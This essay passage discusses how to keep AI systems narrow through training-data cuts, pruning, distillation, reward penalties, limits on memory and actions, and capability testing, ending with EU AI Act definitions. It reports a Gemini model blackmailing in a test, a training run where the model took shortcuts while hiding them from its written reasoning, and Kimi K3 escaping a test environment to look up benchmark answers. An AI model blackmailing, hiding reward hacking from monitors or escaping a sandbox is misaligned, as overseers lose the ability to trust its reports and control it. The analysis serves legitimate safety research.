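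The comparison resembles the experiment that could settle where Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from, and it favours the view that much of such an ability is a by-product. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the released model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, so the cuts presumably came too late to remove what it had learned from its original text. The result also depends on how thorough the cuts were, because repairing a security flaw is a normal programming task, and a filter that looks for attacks might leave many such repairs in the training.

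Filtering examples out of supervised fine-tuning data often fails to remove a habit, and in June 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined why. The team studied Gemini 3 Flash, which sometimes denied that the year was 2026 and sometimes used blackmail in a highly artificial test. Both habits appeared when the team fine-tuned its base model on 10,000 requests answered by another Gemini model, but largely disappeared when models from other companies had written the answers.

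In 734 of the 10,000 cases, an answer mentioned a date. Replacing only Gemini's answers to those requests with answers from the other companies' models removed the confusion about the year, but deleting the requests had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and 540 requests that had led to role play. The researchers suspect either that the answers left after deletion contained milder forms of the habit, or that the model inferred from them what kind of assistant it was supposed to be, including habits they didn't show.

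If this result applies more widely, developers should give a model examples of what to do instead, because related behaviour fills gaps in the training. But the experiment concerned tendencies, and a skill that needs specific knowledge may be easier to remove by deletion.

Google DeepMind reports in a companion post that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, but does not extend this claim to other models. A developer who finds an unwanted trait after reinforcement learning should therefore check the earlier stages before attributing it to the reward.

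### Cutting a broad model down

Another option is to train a network from random parameters on its task alone, as AlphaZero did for each board game. But Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found that networks sometimes have to train on a wide range of tasks to learn a single narrow skill. Their experiments used an artificial set of tasks in which some skills build on others. Networks trained on the wide range learned the simpler skills first, which greatly sped up their learning of the harder ones.

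Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a task requires two simpler skills and a learner hits on each by chance once in a thousand attempts. If training rewards only the full task, the learner has to get both right in the same attempt, which happens once in a million. If training also rewards each skill separately, the learner needs about a thousand attempts for each. The broader training is hundreds of times faster, but it also rewards two skills that the designer may not have wanted as separate abilities.

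A developer could accept this and remove the surplus skills at the end. One method is pruning, which deletes parts of a network. Michaud and colleagues found that skills are often spread across a network and overlap with other skills, so pruning can damage the skill the developer wants or leave some of an unwanted one behind. They investigated an additional training objective that gathers the wanted skills into the parts the developer will keep, while the network unlearns the unwanted ones.

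Further training on the narrow task alone is a less dependable way to remove skills. In the experiments on mathematics training, models that imitated worked solutions became much worse at following instructions, but their low scores do not show that they lost the ability. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 study by Jain and others, which found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training on a suitable task can revive abilities that seemed lost.

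Developers can also use distillation, which here means training a small new model to imitate a large one on the narrow task only. The small model never contains the large model's other skills, so developers don't have to remove them. It may still pick up some of the large model's habits, since the Gemini experiments suggest that answers can pass on more than their subject matter. But the models trained on those answers had already been trained on a large body of text. A model that starts from random parameters and is trained only on invoices would have much less to build such habits from.

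### Penalising a trait

If a trait spreads because it accompanies success, training can charge for it. Soubki and colleagues suggest replacing the reward for the task with

$$r_{\text{aug}}(x,a) = r_{\text{task}}(x,a) - \lambda\, s(x,a)$$

Here $s(x,a)$ measures how strongly answer $a$ to prompt $x$ shows the unwanted trait, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They suggest this for future work and did not test it.

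The earlier example of 100 equally likely answers shows how large the penalty has to be. Forty of the 50 correct answers had the trait, as did 10 of the 50 wrong ones. With a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the answers with the trait earn an average of 0.8 and those without it earn 0.2. A penalty of 0.6 removes this difference. If each training step strengthens answers in proportion to how far their reward exceeds the average, the trait then stops spreading, and a larger penalty makes it rarer. In general, the penalty at which the trait neither gains nor loses ground is

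$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_{\text{task}}, s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

which in this case is 0.15 divided by 0.25. The covariance changes as the model learns, so a developer would have to keep measuring it.

A very large penalty may also lead training to favour wrong answers. If $\lambda$ is above 1, a correct answer with the trait gets less reward than a wrong answer without it. Even a moderate penalty can hurt performance if the trait helps the model succeed, as re-checking does when it catches errors. A developer therefore needs to know whether a trait contributes to success or merely accompanies it before deciding to penalise it.

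The formula also assumes that $s$ measures the trait itself. An accident at Google shows what can happen when a penalty falls on visible signs of the trait instead. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which pressure against taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

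Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as the features that indicate them did, then the number of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the pressure made the model stop mentioning them. The comparison does not show that the pressure also caused the rise in shortcuts, which may have become more common because they earned more reward. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

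The covariance explains both changes. Answers that took a shortcut and discussed it lost reward, but answers that took the same shortcut silently did not, so training favoured silence. A penalty on a skill could go wrong in the same way, because penalties act on behaviour during training and an ability can survive without showing in behaviour. If a developer penalised an invoice agent whenever it wrote a computer program, the agent might stop writing programs where the penalty applied but still be able to write them elsewhere.

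### Limiting memory, horizon, senses and actions

A designer can also restrict the agent itself. The experiments on exploration, navigation and tool use had other purposes, so we can only infer what they imply for keeping a system narrow.

A short horizon should discourage skills that earn reward only after many steps. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward three steps away counts for an eighth of its value, and one twenty steps away counts for about a millionth. An agent could learn to file an invoice in three steps but would have almost no incentive to begin a long scheme. It also could not learn any useful long task.

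The theorem about world models does not show that agents with only immediate goals must have a world model, but they may still acquire one. Othello-GPT, for example, learned to predict one move at a time, yet it came to represent the whole board. Short horizons do not reliably prevent exploration either, as the task with three levers showed. A short horizon therefore removes only one of the reasons an agent might learn a skill.

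Restricting memory should have a more predictable effect, because both exploration and the blind agents' navigation depended on it. But clearing an agent's internal memory is not enough if the agent can write information elsewhere and read it later. The agents on the simulated islands improved at their assigned tasks through their text files alone. An invoice agent could use comment fields and file names in the same way.

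Removing an agent's senses can broaden its skills instead of narrowing them. The blind agents developed maps in their memories, while researchers found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents that could see. If a task is still possible without some piece of information, an agent may learn to work that information out, so a designer who removes a sense should check what the agent learns to use in its place. Withholding information is more likely to keep an agent narrow when the information is irrelevant to the task, because the agent gains nothing by reconstructing it. For instance, an agent that processes invoices does not need to see employees' emails.

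Restricting actions is probably the most dependable of these measures, because it limits what the agent can do regardless of what it has learned. An agent whose only output is one of twelve folder labels cannot mine cryptocurrency. It also gets no practice at using tools, and the experiments with Python suggest that this practice matters. If an agent is allowed to run code, however, that single action lets it do almost anything a computer can do.

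Designers can also misjudge what a short list of actions allows, as box surfing showed in hide-and-seek. Action limits protect only the system that has them. If another company connects the same model to more tools, it can use any skills the limits had blocked.

Developers could also keep the training tasks uniform, since varied tasks make general skills more useful than shortcuts. This would probably make the agent narrower, but also less reliable at its own job, like the CoinRun agents trained on few levels. An invoice agent trained on a single supplier's layout might fail as soon as the supplier moved the total to another corner. An agent that has to handle real documents needs some variety in its training, and that variety will inevitably encourage some skills that apply beyond the training examples.

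### Testing beyond the trained task

A system with a perfect score on its trained task could have almost any set of other skills, as the taxi networks' very different maps showed. A developer who claims a system is narrow therefore has to test it on tasks it is not supposed to be able to do.

Such a test should give the system a fair chance to succeed. *Deep Ignorance* is a good model because it tried to bring the missing knowledge back through examples in the prompt, interference with the network's internal activity, retraining and supplied documents. Each method could reveal something that a plain question would miss. To test for a skill rather than a body of facts, testers could provide the tools the skill needs and allow many attempts.

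The number of attempts in a test matters because people may use the finished system far more often than anyone tested it. If people set a model the same task a million times, it could succeed about 3,000 times even if it failed all 1,024 attempts in the test.

Testers also need to rule out false signs of ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer was correct for 46% of the questions in a standard four-option biology test, so a model could score well above chance without knowing any biology. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second version they showed the model each option separately. A model with internet access could also look up the answers. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 and searched online for the answers to a benchmark.

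Developers should run the same tests on the starting model to separate new skills from old ones. They should also test several versions saved during training, because a skill can appear late in training, as box surfing did. They should repeat the tests after any later training and whenever the system gets new tools.

### Tools, agents and separate services

Developers may not want to keep systems narrow, even if they can. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), however, that narrow systems could be enough. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a component, another test it, and others develop new services. Together they could do anything a single general agent could, without any one system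 pursuing broad, long-term goals of its own.

Drexler argued that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still perform a bounded task safely, so the finding that a narrow skill can require broad training damages his proposal less than it first appears to. It does mean that services would often be separated by their tasks and permissions, because many of them might share the same underlying model. A service would then have skills it was never supposed to use.

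The writer Gwern Branwen argued against relying on such restraint in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). In this debate, a tool gives people information and leaves the decisions to them, as a map program does when it suggests a route, while an agent acts on its own decisions. Gwern's economic argument is that people are slow and expensive, so a company that lets its system act directly will outcompete one that waits for human approval. For example, a trading program that needed approval for every trade would lose to one that could trade without it.

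He also argued that agents are better at thinking and learning, because choosing actions helps with a system's internal computation as well as with acting on the world. A system that can decide which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to work on a problem will make better use of its resources than one for which these choices are fixed in advance. The agents that learned to choose informative interventions and the language models that learned when to run code support this point.

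Gwern uses "want" in his title as a figure of speech. His argument is mainly about developers' incentives, and he does not predict that a map program will turn into an agent during training. Events since 2016 fit the argument about incentives well, because companies now train language models directly to use tools and carry out long tasks, as Amazon did with Rufus-Air. Systems may most often fail to stay narrow because someone decides to broaden them.

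Drexler's side can reasonably reply that incentives also favour reliability. A customer who needs invoices sorted has little use for an agent that can do other things and must therefore be watched. Narrow services may survive wherever mistakes are expensive and the task is stable. The two arguments mostly apply to different markets, but one company building a powerful general agent could be enough to create the danger Drexler hoped to avoid.

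Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed another way to separate ability from agency in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have very broad knowledge but no goals for changing the world. One part would form theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express how uncertain they were. Training would reward the system for explaining data accurately, never for bringing about an outcome. Such a system could help with research. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

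This design tries to keep the system's role narrow while letting its knowledge be broad. It removes the usual reason for instrumental skills, because a system that isn't rewarded for events in the world has no use for a key, a fort or more computing power. But it would still learn how such things work, since a good theory of the world includes how agents get what they want. Anyone could ask the system which action would most probably achieve some goal and have a simple program carry out the answer. The system and the program would together be an agent, even if the system alone was not. Keeping a Scientist AI non-agentic would therefore depend on controlling how people used it as well as on how they trained it.

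Training for prediction has also produced internal representations of boards and maps that nobody asked for, so it may produce other unintended structures. None of the experiments on those networks found that prediction alone had given them goals, but the networks were small and their subjects were simple, so Bengio and colleagues' proposal needs tests at a much larger scale.

### Narrow and general models in European law

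Legislators, like developers, have to decide which systems count as general. The European Union's AI Act (2024) places special duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. The definition depends on what the model can do and applies regardless of how the provider puts the model on the market, so a company cannot escape it by advertising a general model for one purpose.

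Measuring generality directly would require agreement on how many tasks make a wide range and how different they have to be. As a rough guide, the Act's introductory recitals suggest that a model has significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, such as predicting text.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose the amount of computation as a measure partly because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number.

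The models from *Deep Ignorance* show how these indications can disagree. A common estimate of the operations in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which here gives

$$6 \times 6.9 \times 10^{9} \times 5.5 \times 10^{11} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22}$$

This is less than a quarter of the Commission's threshold, so the models would not meet the indicative criterion in the guidelines. However, they have nearly seven times as many parameters as the recitals mention. Removing text about biological weapons from their training data makes little difference under either measure, because a model that lacks one subject can still be general.

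The Commission allows exceptions to its threshold. A model above it falls outside the definition if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below it falls inside if it is exceptionally general. The guidelines give examples of models that are too narrow despite heavy training, including one for transcribing speech and one for playing chess or video games. Each example describes what the developer trained the model to do, which is evidence of narrowness, but the guidelines exclude the model because it can competently do little else.

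This evidence could mislead the authorities when narrow training produces general skills. The XLand agent, for example, learned to pursue hundreds of thousands of goals in simulated worlds, but it generates movements rather than text, images or video. An agent like this would not meet the Commission's indication, however much computing power its training took. Someone would have to notice its range of abilities and argue that it was an exception. Excluding game-playing models is safe for a single-game program like AlphaZero, but the exclusion would need to be reconsidered if an agent trained on games began to do well at other things.

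The Act takes a different approach to finished systems. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. In several sensitive areas, such as employment and education, the Act exempts a system from the high-risk category if it is intended to perform a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk. One example in the recitals is sorting incoming documents into categories.

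The company with the invoice agent could therefore have a system that the law treats as narrow, running on a model that the law treats as general-purpose. This is consistent, because the law regulates systems according to how people use them and models according to what they can do. But the company can't tell from a narrow intended purpose which unrewarded skills the agent has. To find out, it has to run the tests itself or rely on the model's provider to have run them.
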